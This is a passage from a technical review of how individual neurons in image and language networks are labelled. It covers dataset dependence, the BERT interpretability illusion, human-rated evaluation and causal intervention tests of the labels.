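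They compared the 123 neurons whose best label reached the cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. The layer has 512 neurons, so the comparison leaves out 389 for which at least one dataset offered no acceptable label. Some of the results, with IoU in brackets:

| Neuron | Label from Pascal | Label from ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | bus (0.200) | autobus (0.067) |
| 438 | airplane (0.235) | plane (0.045) |
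| 446 | TV monitor (0.086) | pool table (0.193) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |

In the published main text of *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 60 of the 123 neurons received very different labels. The supplement gives 69 (56%) and lists them all. The list does contain 69 neurons, so 69 is the better figure.

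Which labels count as "very different" is a matter of judgement. The 69 include two neurons labelled "car" with one dataset and "bus" with the other, while "runway" and "airplane" count as similar. By a stricter count, using the supplement's full list of labels, 32 of the 123 neurons (26%) got the same concept from both datasets. Only 24 of these got exactly the same word, and the other eight got two names for one thing, such as "plane" and "airplane". The other 22 neurons counted as similar got related concepts, such as "sea" and "water".

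For comparison, two resamples gave the same Network Dissection label to between 63% and 79% of neurons in ResNet-50. Changing the dataset therefore seems to alter labels much more than resampling it does, but some of the disagreement between ADE20k and Pascal must be sampling error, because both are much smaller than Broden, which has about 63,000 images. Labelling the same neurons with two random halves of ADE20k would show how much of the disagreement arises without changing the source.

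### How a fixed neuron gets two labels

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets do. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but in only 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images also tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Network Dissection is especially sensitive to such differences because it sets its 0.5% firing threshold separately for each dataset. Take an invented neuron that responds most strongly to buses, less strongly to tents, and weakly to everything else. Suppose buses and tents cover these shares of the positions in two datasets:

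| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Positions covered by buses | 1% | 0.01% |
| Positions covered by tents | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| IoU of "bus" | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| IoU of "tent" | 0 | 0.80 |

In the first dataset, half of the bus positions are enough to fill the quota. The neuron fires nowhere else, so the IoU of "bus" is 0.5/1. The second dataset has hardly any buses, so the threshold drops until the neuron also fires on all the tents and on another 0.09% of positions. The IoU of "tent" is then 0.4/0.5, and that of "bus" is 0.01/0.5. The same neuron is therefore confidently labelled "bus" on the first dataset and "tent" on the second.

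The same effect changes scores even when the labels agree. Neuron 438 is labeled as responding to aircraft on both datasets, but its IoU is 0.235 on Pascal and 0.045 on ADE20k. If the ADE20k score had been slightly lower, the method would have reported no label.

AUROC would do better in the invented example because it doesn't depend on how common a concept is. All buses activate the neuron more than anything else does, so the AUROC of "bus" is 1 in both datasets, with "tent" a close second in the dataset with many tents. Using AUROC protects the user only against differences in frequency, since the score still depends on which images serve as negatives and on whether the buses in the two datasets look alike.

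### Are these neurons polysemantic?

A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses could get the label "pool table" from a dataset with many pool tables and "horse" from one with many horses. Both labels would be right but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring both labels on both datasets for each of the 69 neurons. The two concepts both scored above 0.04 on the same dataset for only seven neurons. They conclude that polysemantic neurons do not explain the disagreement.

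The conclusion is stronger than the test allows. The invented neuron responds to two unrelated things by construction, but it would fail this test in both datasets, with scores of 0.50 and 0 in one and 0.80 and 0.02 in the other. A concept that is rare in a dataset has a low IoU there even if the neuron responds to it. This could easily explain neuron 239's scores, which are 0.171 on Pascal and 0.011 on ADE20k for "horse", and zero on Pascal and 0.069 on ADE20k for "pool table".

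Names cause a second problem. In the supplement's list, "bus", "train", "airplane" and "tvmonitor" score exactly zero on ADE20k for every neuron. ADE20k does contain such objects, but apparently under other names, since some neurons get the ADE20k labels "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane". This affects 25 of the 69 neurons, for which the test compared a real score with a meaningless zero.

The missing scores can't be higher than the scores of the labels chosen on ADE20k. For neuron 257, "autobus" was among the candidates, so it scored no more than the 0.042 of "tent", the label chosen. That is less than a sixth of the score of "bus" on Pascal. For neuron 446, the label chosen on ADE20k scored 0.193, so the missing score for television sets could be well above the cut-off. Repeating the test with matched names and AUROC instead of IoU would better show how many of the 69 neurons have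 two functions.

### Concepts as directions

The problem extends beyond single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried TCAV, a method that represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. To represent "ceiling", for example, the user trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations to separate images with a ceiling from images without one. The classifier's weights form the concept's vector.

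They trained such vectors for 32 reasonably common concepts on each dataset. The classifiers worked well on their own data, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. (The main text gives 0.078, but the values in the supplement average to 0.087, so two digits were probably swapped.) The highest similarity was 0.267, for "ceiling", and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative, at −0.024. Two random directions in a space of 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within 0.09 of zero, so most of these pairs were hardly more alike than random ones.

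The ADE20k vector might still find ceilings in Pascal, because neurons in a layer are often correlated, and when they are, many different sets of weights separate the same images almost equally well. Testing each vector on the other dataset would show whether it works there. But because the cosines are low, people shouldn't treat such a vector as *the* direction in which the network represents ceilings.

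### How well a dataset suits the network

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to its training data, and offer a way to measure the similarity. They erased the last layer of the scene classifier and retrained it on the probing images to reproduce the original network's predictions. If the probing images covered everything the network distinguishes, the new layer should come close to the old one. It matched the original predictions 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with images from the collection it was trained on, the figure was 89.3%.

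By this measure ADE20k suits the scene classifier better, so a user who had to choose would prefer "pool table" to "horse" for neuron 239. The gap may be partly due to dataset size, since Pascal has only half as many images from which the layer must learn 365 kinds of scene. Cutting ADE20k to Pascal's size before retraining would remove the size advantage.

They also conclude that explanations from a probing dataset can be used only for images from the same distribution. This slightly overstates their results, because 54 of the 123 neurons kept the same or a similar label. It is still sound advice, since nobody could have identified those 54 without testing the neurons on the second dataset.

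### Language models: the BERT illusion

Researchers had already found the same problem in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

When the probing data were questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. With passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. With sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Most readers who saw only one of these lists would have been convinced that they had found the neuron's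 function.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

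So the patterns were mostly real, in the sense that random sentences rarely produced them, but they didn't carry over from one text collection to another. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The sample was small, and annotators varied widely in how readily they saw patterns, but the difference between 80% and 14% is too large to be explained by these limitations.

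In BERT, a random direction looked just as meaningful as a neuron, whereas a random rotation in the image network of Bau and colleagues removed most of the distinct concepts. The two studies measured different things, since the BERT study looked for patterns visible to people and Bau and colleagues looked for matches with a fixed list of concepts. Still, the BERT result suggests that a clear theme among a unit's top inputs is weak evidence that the unit detects that theme.

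Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two facts about the data and the model. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector with high accuracy. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together in that space. The top sentences for any direction come from the far edge of the region their collection occupies. This edge is in a different place for each collection, and the sentences there tend to share a subject.

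Across all neurons, in 62% of the pairs of collections, the ten highest activations in one collection all exceeded the ten highest in the other, so the other collection never reached the range in which the neuron was most active. Among the Quora questions, the 1% farthest from the rest supplied 48% of all top activations, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

Some of BERT's directions did have a consistent meaning, however. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections. That is far more than chance would produce in four collections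 together, but a trend found in one collection had only about a one in seventeen chance of holding in the same direction in all four.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its method is less prone to this illusion because it studies neurons associated with predicting one particular next token (a word or piece of a word), which should behave more consistently across contexts. Its text comes from the Pile, a large mixture of smaller datasets, and the top examples in every set it used came from at least two of them. This is a sensible precaution that takes little effort, but two sources are still few, and the paper accepts that the illusion could occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text.

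### Why resampling misses a change of dataset

A resample contains only images that were already in the dataset, in roughly the same proportions. If 12.0% of Pascal's 10,103 images show a dog, dogs will appear in between 11.4% and 12.6% of the images in about 95% of resamples. No resample will come close to ADE20k's 0.5%. Resampling also can't turn a close-up of a dog on a bed into a photograph of a whole bedroom. All of BE's runs therefore share the collection's peculiarities, and so do certificates that cover a few edited images.

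The formulas make the same point. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the probing dataset and $Q$ the one behind another source, and write $\mathrm{sim}_P$ and $\mathrm{sim}_Q$ for the true similarities under each. If the generalisation bound holds for the probing data, then for every concept

$$\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}_P(f,c)-\mathrm{sim}_Q(f,c)\bigr| \;\le\; r \;+\; \bigl|\mathrm{sim}_P(f,c)-\mathrm{sim}_Q(f,c)\bigr| .$$

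More images shrink $r$ towards zero but don't change the second term. More data can even make the labels look more reliable than they are. With enough images from each source, BE might return "pool table" in every run on ADE20k and "horse" in every run on Pascal. Both labels would be faithful in the sense of the theorems, because each would have the highest true similarity for its own distribution.

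For accuracy, the second term is never larger than the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the biggest difference in the probabilities that they give to any one event. But if a classifier can tell equal samples from the two sources apart with 95% accuracy, that distance is at least $2\times0.95-1=0.9$. The bound would then allow the neuron's accuracy to be 0.95 on one source and 0.05 on the other. For datasets as easy to separate as those of Bolukbasi and colleagues, a general bound like this guarantees almost nothing, so the user has to measure the term.

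The concept set can change along with the images, and the inequality doesn't cover this because it compares the same concept under $P$ and $Q$. "Cradle" was the best label on ADE20k for four of the 123 neurons, but it scored exactly zero on Pascal for all four, probably because Pascal has few or no labelled cradles. A method can't choose a concept that the annotators didn't mark, and resampling never reveals the missing concept because every run searches the same list.

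None of this depends on $f$ being a single neuron, so it applies equally to directions and to the features of sparse autoencoders.

The most direct check is to take a neuron's label from one dataset and measure its AUROC or recall on another, after matching the concept names. This also tests whether a label not chosen on the second dataset still describes part of what the neuron does. Without new images, users of Broden can leave out one of its five collections at a time, rerun the method and see which omissions change the label, provided that the remaining collections still have annotations for the concepts concerned. BE on the whole of Broden can't show this because it keeps the proportions of the collections nearly fixed. For the chest X-ray network, the equivalent is to label the neuron again with films from a second hospital, ideally one that doesn't use the same markings.

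## What human ratings and interventions add

A label can stay the same when the dataset changes and still be wrong, so someone eventually has to check it against the images. According to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025), paid raters in earlier studies usually saw the images that activated a neuron most, next to one or more labels, and rated how well each label fitted the images.

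Asking people to rate how well a label fits a neuron's most activating images does not test whether the neuron responds to the concept wherever it appears. Suppose a neuron's ten strongest images all show buses. Raters should give full marks to "bus", but also to "vehicle" and "outdoor scene". Their answers would be the same if the neuron did not respond to any car or lorry in the dataset, because they never see the images that don't activate it. The rating estimates precision (which the paper calls recall) for only the strongest activations, and precision failed the Extra Labels test.

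### Raters who never judge the label

*Beyond Top Activations*, the full version of that study, measures the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept across all images, so its raters have a different task. They see a label and 15 images, and select the images that contain the concept. They don't know how strongly any image activates the neuron, and they aren't asked whether the label is good. Their selections serve as $c(x)$, which a program uses to calculate the score.

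Cost limits how many human ratings can be collected. At 0.4 cents per judgement, three judgements of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost \$600 for a single label. Rating a random sample of images is cheaper but usually useless. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a sample of 180 images contains no example of it about five times out of six, which leaves the correlation undefined.

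The solution is importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and corrects for this afterwards. Correlation is an average over images,

$$\mathrm{corr}(f,c)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \bar a_i\,\bar c_i ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ are the activation and the concept value after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An image matters to this average in proportion to the size of its product, so the best plan is to draw image $i$ with probability proportional to $|\bar a_i\bar c_i|$. The concept values are what the study is meant to find out, so the researchers use estimates from SigLIP, the vision-language model, to choose the images. They then weight each image by $p/q$, its probability under random sampling divided by its probability under this plan. An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts for a tenth as much.

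They also make a fifth of the draws completely at random, so that images that contain the concept but that SigLIP overlooked can still appear. This also caps each image's weight at 5, which limits how much one odd image can distort the result.

How much this helps depends on SigLIP. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports a simulation on the 2,048 neurons of a late layer of ResNet-50, using the dataset's own labels in place of raters and 180 images per neuron. The errors below are average distances from the true correlation, as a percentage of it:

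| SigLIP's AUROC for the concept | Neurons | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

When SigLIP can barely recognize a concept, guided sampling does no harm but brings almost no benefit. All the labels in this simulation were ImageNet classes or broader categories, most of which SigLIP recognizes well. For a subtle texture, or a sign on a medical scan, the first row is probably the better guide. Users without a suitable model can sample by activation alone, which is still clearly better than random sampling.

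### Combining unreliable answers

Raters make mistakes. In a trial with ten neurons whose concepts were ImageNet classes, the researchers compared the answers of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with the dataset's labels and estimated an error rate of about 23%. At that rate, most images marked as containing a rare concept would not contain it. For example, if 50 of 50,000 images contain a heron and one rater judged all 50,000, the rater would correctly mark about 38 heron images and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

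We can work out the effect on the correlation if the mistakes are unrelated to the neuron. Let $\eta$ be the error rate, $\rho$ the frequency of the concept and $\rho'=\eta+\rho(1-2\eta)$ the share of images that the rater marks. The true correlation is then multiplied by

$$(1-2\eta)\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{\rho'(1-\rho')}} .$$

For the heron this factor is 0.04, so a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.02. A majority vote of three raters raises the factor only to about 0.07.

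*Beyond Top Activations* replaces the vote with Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability that the image contains the concept. Each "yes" multiplies the odds by $0.77/0.23\approx3.3$, and each "no" divides them by the same number. The resulting probability serves as $c(x)$. With three raters, the rule gives the following for three different priors:

| "Yes" answers | Majority vote | Prior 5% | Prior 90% | Prior 0.1% |
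|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | 0.1% | 19% | 0.0% |
| 1 | absent | 1.5% | 73% | 0.0% |
| 2 | present | 15% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 3 | present | 66% | 99.7% | 3.6% |

The prior can be either a fixed 5% for every image or SigLIP's estimate for that image. SigLIP's estimate was more accurate in the trial, but using it gives SigLIP a lot of influence over the result, as the last column shows. If SigLIP gives a concept a very low probability, the result hardly changes even when three raters all see the concept.

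The researchers estimate that guided sampling reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and that the Bayesian rule reduces the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they lower the cost of a study of 1,000 labels from about \$90,000 to \$2,160, which pays for 180 images per label and three raters per image. The expected error is about 20% with SigLIP's prior and 25% with a uniform prior.

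In the same trial, SigLIP alone was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per label with the uniform prior. The large study collected 540 per label, which suggests that human ratings alone would have been slightly less accurate than SigLIP alone. However, the researchers chose clear and familiar concepts for the trial, and SigLIP may do much worse on the vaguer labels that methods produce for hidden neurons.

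### How the methods rank

The large study covered 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Raters evaluated labels from five methods. Besides CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, these were:

- Linear Explanations, the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng, here limited to one concept;
- Describe-and-Dissect, in which a language model writes the label from descriptions of a neuron's top images;
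- MAIA, a language-model agent that can look at top images, generate new ones and edit existing ones before it settles on a label.

The scores are average correlations. "Raters alone" means the uniform prior, although SigLIP still guided the choice of images.

| Method | ResNet-50, raters and SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters alone | ViT-B/16, raters and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
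| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. The researchers say this is because it tries to fit the neuron's whole range of activations, while the others concentrate on the strongest ones. That is plausible, but the size of its lead is doubtful because a prior from SigLIP may favour the tested version, which uses SigLIP to choose its labels. On the vision transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.088 with SigLIP's prior and 0.008 without it. With raters alone, the difference is not statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Both methods labelled the same neurons, so a test that paired the scores neuron by neuron might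 be more sensitive.

Human raters did not evaluate Network Dissection, because the researchers first compared eight methods with SigLIP alone and kept only the best five. Its ResNet-50 score was as low as in the earlier comparison by Oikarinen and Weng, and on the vision transformer it scored only 0.034, compared with 0.185 for CLIP-Dissect. It was at a disadvantage here because Broden has few of the animal species that late layers of an ImageNet model respond to, and because the neurons in this transformer layer give a single number per image instead of a map, so the researchers had to copy that number to every position. They say it might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained to recognise scenes.

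The two methods built on language models did no better than the simpler ones, despite needing more compute. MAIA would need roughly 255 hours to label the ResNet-50 layer, while CLIP-Dissect needs about five minutes. MAIA sometimes gives the best label, such as "vibrant green elements in nature" for one neuron, but at other times it returns "undetermined selectivity". The ranking below first place is also somewhat uncertain. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect ranked ahead of INVERT in the smaller 2025 study by Oikarinen and colleagues, but behind it in the larger one.

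No average in the table exceeds 0.25, partly because of noise from the raters, who agreed with each other only weakly. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the transformer labels, compared with 0.40 in the trial. Three of the researchers reached 0.77 when they rated images from the trial. The lower agreement in the main study suggests that the raters' error rate there was above the 23% that the Bayesian rule assumes, though vague labels also lead careful raters to disagree.

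A label's score also depends on how interpretable the unit is, regardless of who rates it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that scoring a unit through its label makes it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of the unit. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study fires for both trains and invertebrates, so no single concept could have scored well. A transformer neuron that seems to respond only to mountain goats got a label with a correlation above 0.5. A user who sees a low score therefore doesn't know whether to look for a better label or give up on the neuron.

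### Removing units

Even careful human ratings only help establish when a neuron fires. They don't show whether the network uses the neuron as its label suggests. That is a causal question, and the direct way to answer it is to change the neuron and observe the effect on the network.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues set the activations of individual units to zero in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, which has 512 units, and measured how well the network could still tell a given kind of scene from others. For ski resorts, the units whose removal reduced accuracy the most included ones that Network Dissection had matched to snow and mountains. Removing the 20 most important units for a class brought accuracy on that class close to chance, while removing the other 492 reduced it only a little.

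This shows that the network's ability to recognise a scene depends on a small group of units, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are correct. The researchers identified the important units by how much removing them hurt recognition, and only then checked whether their labels made sense. People easily see sense in such lists, and "snow", "white slope" and "winter" would all have seemed right for a ski resort. A stricter test would be to predict from the labels which classes the network will recognise less well when each unit is removed, and then compare those predictions with ones made from shuffled labels.

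Their experiments with a network that generates pictures of scenes come closer to this. They selected units because they matched trees, switched them off, and found that trees disappeared from the pictures. Switching on units for doors added doors, but only where a door was plausible. In these cases, the label was assigned before the intervention and correctly predicted its effect. The door result also shows that the units' effect depends on the rest of the network, which a one-word label can't express.

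### Testing labels in a language model

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether labels correctly describe both the inputs that activate a neuron and the neuron's effects. They tested labels published earlier that year by Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Bills and colleagues scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it, then calculating the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

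For the test on inputs, Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They used each label to predict whether its neuron would activate at all.

1. For each label, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and placed them in sentences. If the neuron stays silent on these, the label is too broad.
2. The researchers searched a large body of text for words that do activate the neuron, and had the language model decide whether the label covers them. If it doesn't, the label leaves something out.
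3. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that their labels covered (recall), and the labels covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired (precision). These were the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence. The neuron for "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is demanding because any activation above zero counts as firing, so the precision figure is too harsh if a label is read as describing only strong activations. The low recall is harder to explain this way, since the neurons didn't respond even weakly to more than a third of the examples their labels covered.

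Labels with such errors could still score highly because of how Bills and colleagues chose the text for scoring. They used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The label's score can fall only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, this happens about 0.5% of the time, so the wrong label usually gets a perfect score.

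Huang and colleagues also asked whether several neurons together predict a label's concept better than one does. They trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of $N$ neurons, taking either those whose labels were closest in meaning or neurons picked at random, and compared the F1 scores:

| Neurons used | F1, neurons with matching labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
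| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A single neuron labeled with a concept is much more informative about that concept than a random neuron, so the labels contain some information. But 16 labeled neurons are only slightly more informative than 16 random ones. Evidence of the concept is spread throughout the layer, including in neurons without its label.

### Swapping one activation for another

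To test effects, Huang and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has on a different input, rather than removing the neuron. They call this an interchange intervention. One example prompt is "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with 2024.

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but give the neuron the recorded activation.
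3. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should now be 2001.

This is more specific than deleting a neuron, which can make a model fail for many reasons, such as an unusual activation that disrupts later layers. Here the label predicts one particular wrong answer, and few other explanations would account for it.

They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, which together account for 80,000 of the labels. In one task, the model had to name a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in three ways: by GPT-4's label and score, at random, and by how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with the concept's words in the test prompts. They then swapped the top $K$ percent of neurons in each ranking at once, with $K$ ranging from 1 to 100, and counted how often the model gave the predicted answer.

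On most tasks, using GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The labels beat random selection only for numbers, and even there they were far behind the third ranking. The third ranking did much better than both. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by association accounted for 80% of the effect, but in GPT-2 XL that is 1,280 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

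They conclude that individual neurons are not the best unit of analysis, and the experiment partly supports this. The experiment does not count against input-based labelling as such, because the ranking that worked also used only the inputs on which neurons fire. That ranking had the advantage of drawing on the same prompts as the test, but its success suggests that GPT-4's labels failed partly because they described the neurons' inputs badly.

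The single-neuron test is also too strict for most labels. If a hundred neurons each carry a little of the information about the year, replacing one will hardly alter the answer, even if all of them are labelled correctly. Later experiments with language models used attribution methods, which estimate each neuron's effect on the output, to select neurons from the same kind of layer. About a hundred neurons selected this way, far fewer than 1,280, were enough to control behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

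Polysemantic neurons complicate all these interventions, because a change meant for one function disturbs the others. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly linked to one concept in a language model respond to several, but that these concepts tend to occupy activation ranges with little overlap. It therefore proposes intervening only within the target concept's range. If "dog" occupies the middle of a neuron's range and "snow" the top, a researcher could suppress "dog" and leave "snow" alone.

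### Labels based on effects

To describe what a neuron does to the output, one can also derive its label from the output. In 2025 Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared output-based labels with labels from activating inputs for features of language models. They derived the output-based labels either from the words that became more probable when they amplified a feature or from a direct calculation of the words that the feature's weights promote. These labels described the features' effects on the model's text better than the input-based labels did. A combination of both kinds did best on tests of both inputs and outputs.

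There is no reason to expect the two labels to agree. A neuron in a scene classifier might fire on snow and raise the score for "ski resort" while lowering the score for "beach". Its input label would be "snow" and its output label would be "ski resort, not beach", and both would be correct. Disagreement is an error only if someone has used one label in place of the other. The bounds and resampling methods discussed earlier apply to the input label. In principle, the same mathematics would work for an output label, given independently sampled inputs and a measure of similarity between a concept and the neuron's effect on each input, but the table of rates from Yan and colleagues includes no such metric.

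### Stable but causally irrelevant

Resampling takes less work than intervening on neurons, but a result that stays stable across samples may not be causal. In recent experiments on language models, researchers ranked neurons by several methods and then tested the rankings by setting the selected neurons to zero. Some of the methods whose rankings hardly changed from one sample of data to another were among the worst at finding the neurons that mattered.

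Ranking neurons by the size of their weights gives the same list for every dataset, because weights don't depend on the probing data. The ranking is perfectly stable, but it may contain no information about a neuron's role in a given task. A stable label can be similarly uninformative, as "wall" might be on the vision transformer, and later layers may not use the neuron at all.

### Must there be one correct explanation?

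Causal tests have their own difficulty because several explanations can pass. Suppose two neurons both fire on buses, and the network answers "bus" if at least one of them fires. Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so by this test neither matters, but after removing both, the network can no longer answer "bus". If we instead test which neuron is enough to produce the answer, both pass.

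In 2025 Méloux and colleagues examined how common this is, using networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that they could check every candidate explanation against the usual criteria. Many explanations passed. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under causal tests. There is little sign that larger networks have fewer competing explanations. In language models, different attribution methods can identify largely separate sets of neurons that are each enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, so none of them is the only mechanism.

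This affects causal claims more than input-based labels. Once the neuron, the concept and the distribution are fixed, their similarity is a definite number, and the best concept in $C$ is unique unless there is a tie. But near-ties can be systematic, as between opacity and the hospital's markings in the X-ray example. More films from the same source would hardly help there, but erasing the markings and checking whether the neuron still fires would. MAIA's editing tools allow this kind of intervention on photographs. It tests what activates the neuron, but not what the network does with that activation.

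### What an input-based label claims

An input-based label describes when a neuron fires, so it should not be judged by the neuron's effect on later layers. It can be correct even if those layers don't use the neuron's output. *Beyond Top Activations* evaluates only input-based labels and says that output-based labels need a different method of evaluation.

For some uses, good input-based labels are enough, and it doesn't matter what the network itself does with the neurons. In one experiment in the paper's supplement, the researchers looked for neurons in ResNet-50 that could recognise classes the network had never been trained on. For each class in another dataset, they took the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name and measured how well its activation alone picked out that class. With labels from Linear Explanations, the average AUROC was 0.79 on the ten classes of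 CIFAR-10 and 0.73 on the scenes of Places365. With labels from Describe-and-Dissect, it was 0.70 and 0.69.

But people often study neurons to explain a network's decisions. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, treats locating mechanisms and validating them causally as the main goal of at least part of the field. It also notes that some researchers think causal analysis is what distinguishes the field. For them, an input-based label is at most a hypothesis to test experimentally.

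The clinician with the chest X-ray needs an attribution method to establish that the prediction depended on this neuron, and a label that correctly describes what activated the neuron on this film. High precision at the top of the neuron's range doesn't show that the label is right for a film that activated the neuron only moderately. A successful intervention doesn't show that the label is right either, because switching the neuron off could cancel the pneumonia prediction whether the neuron responds to lung opacity or to the hospital's markings.
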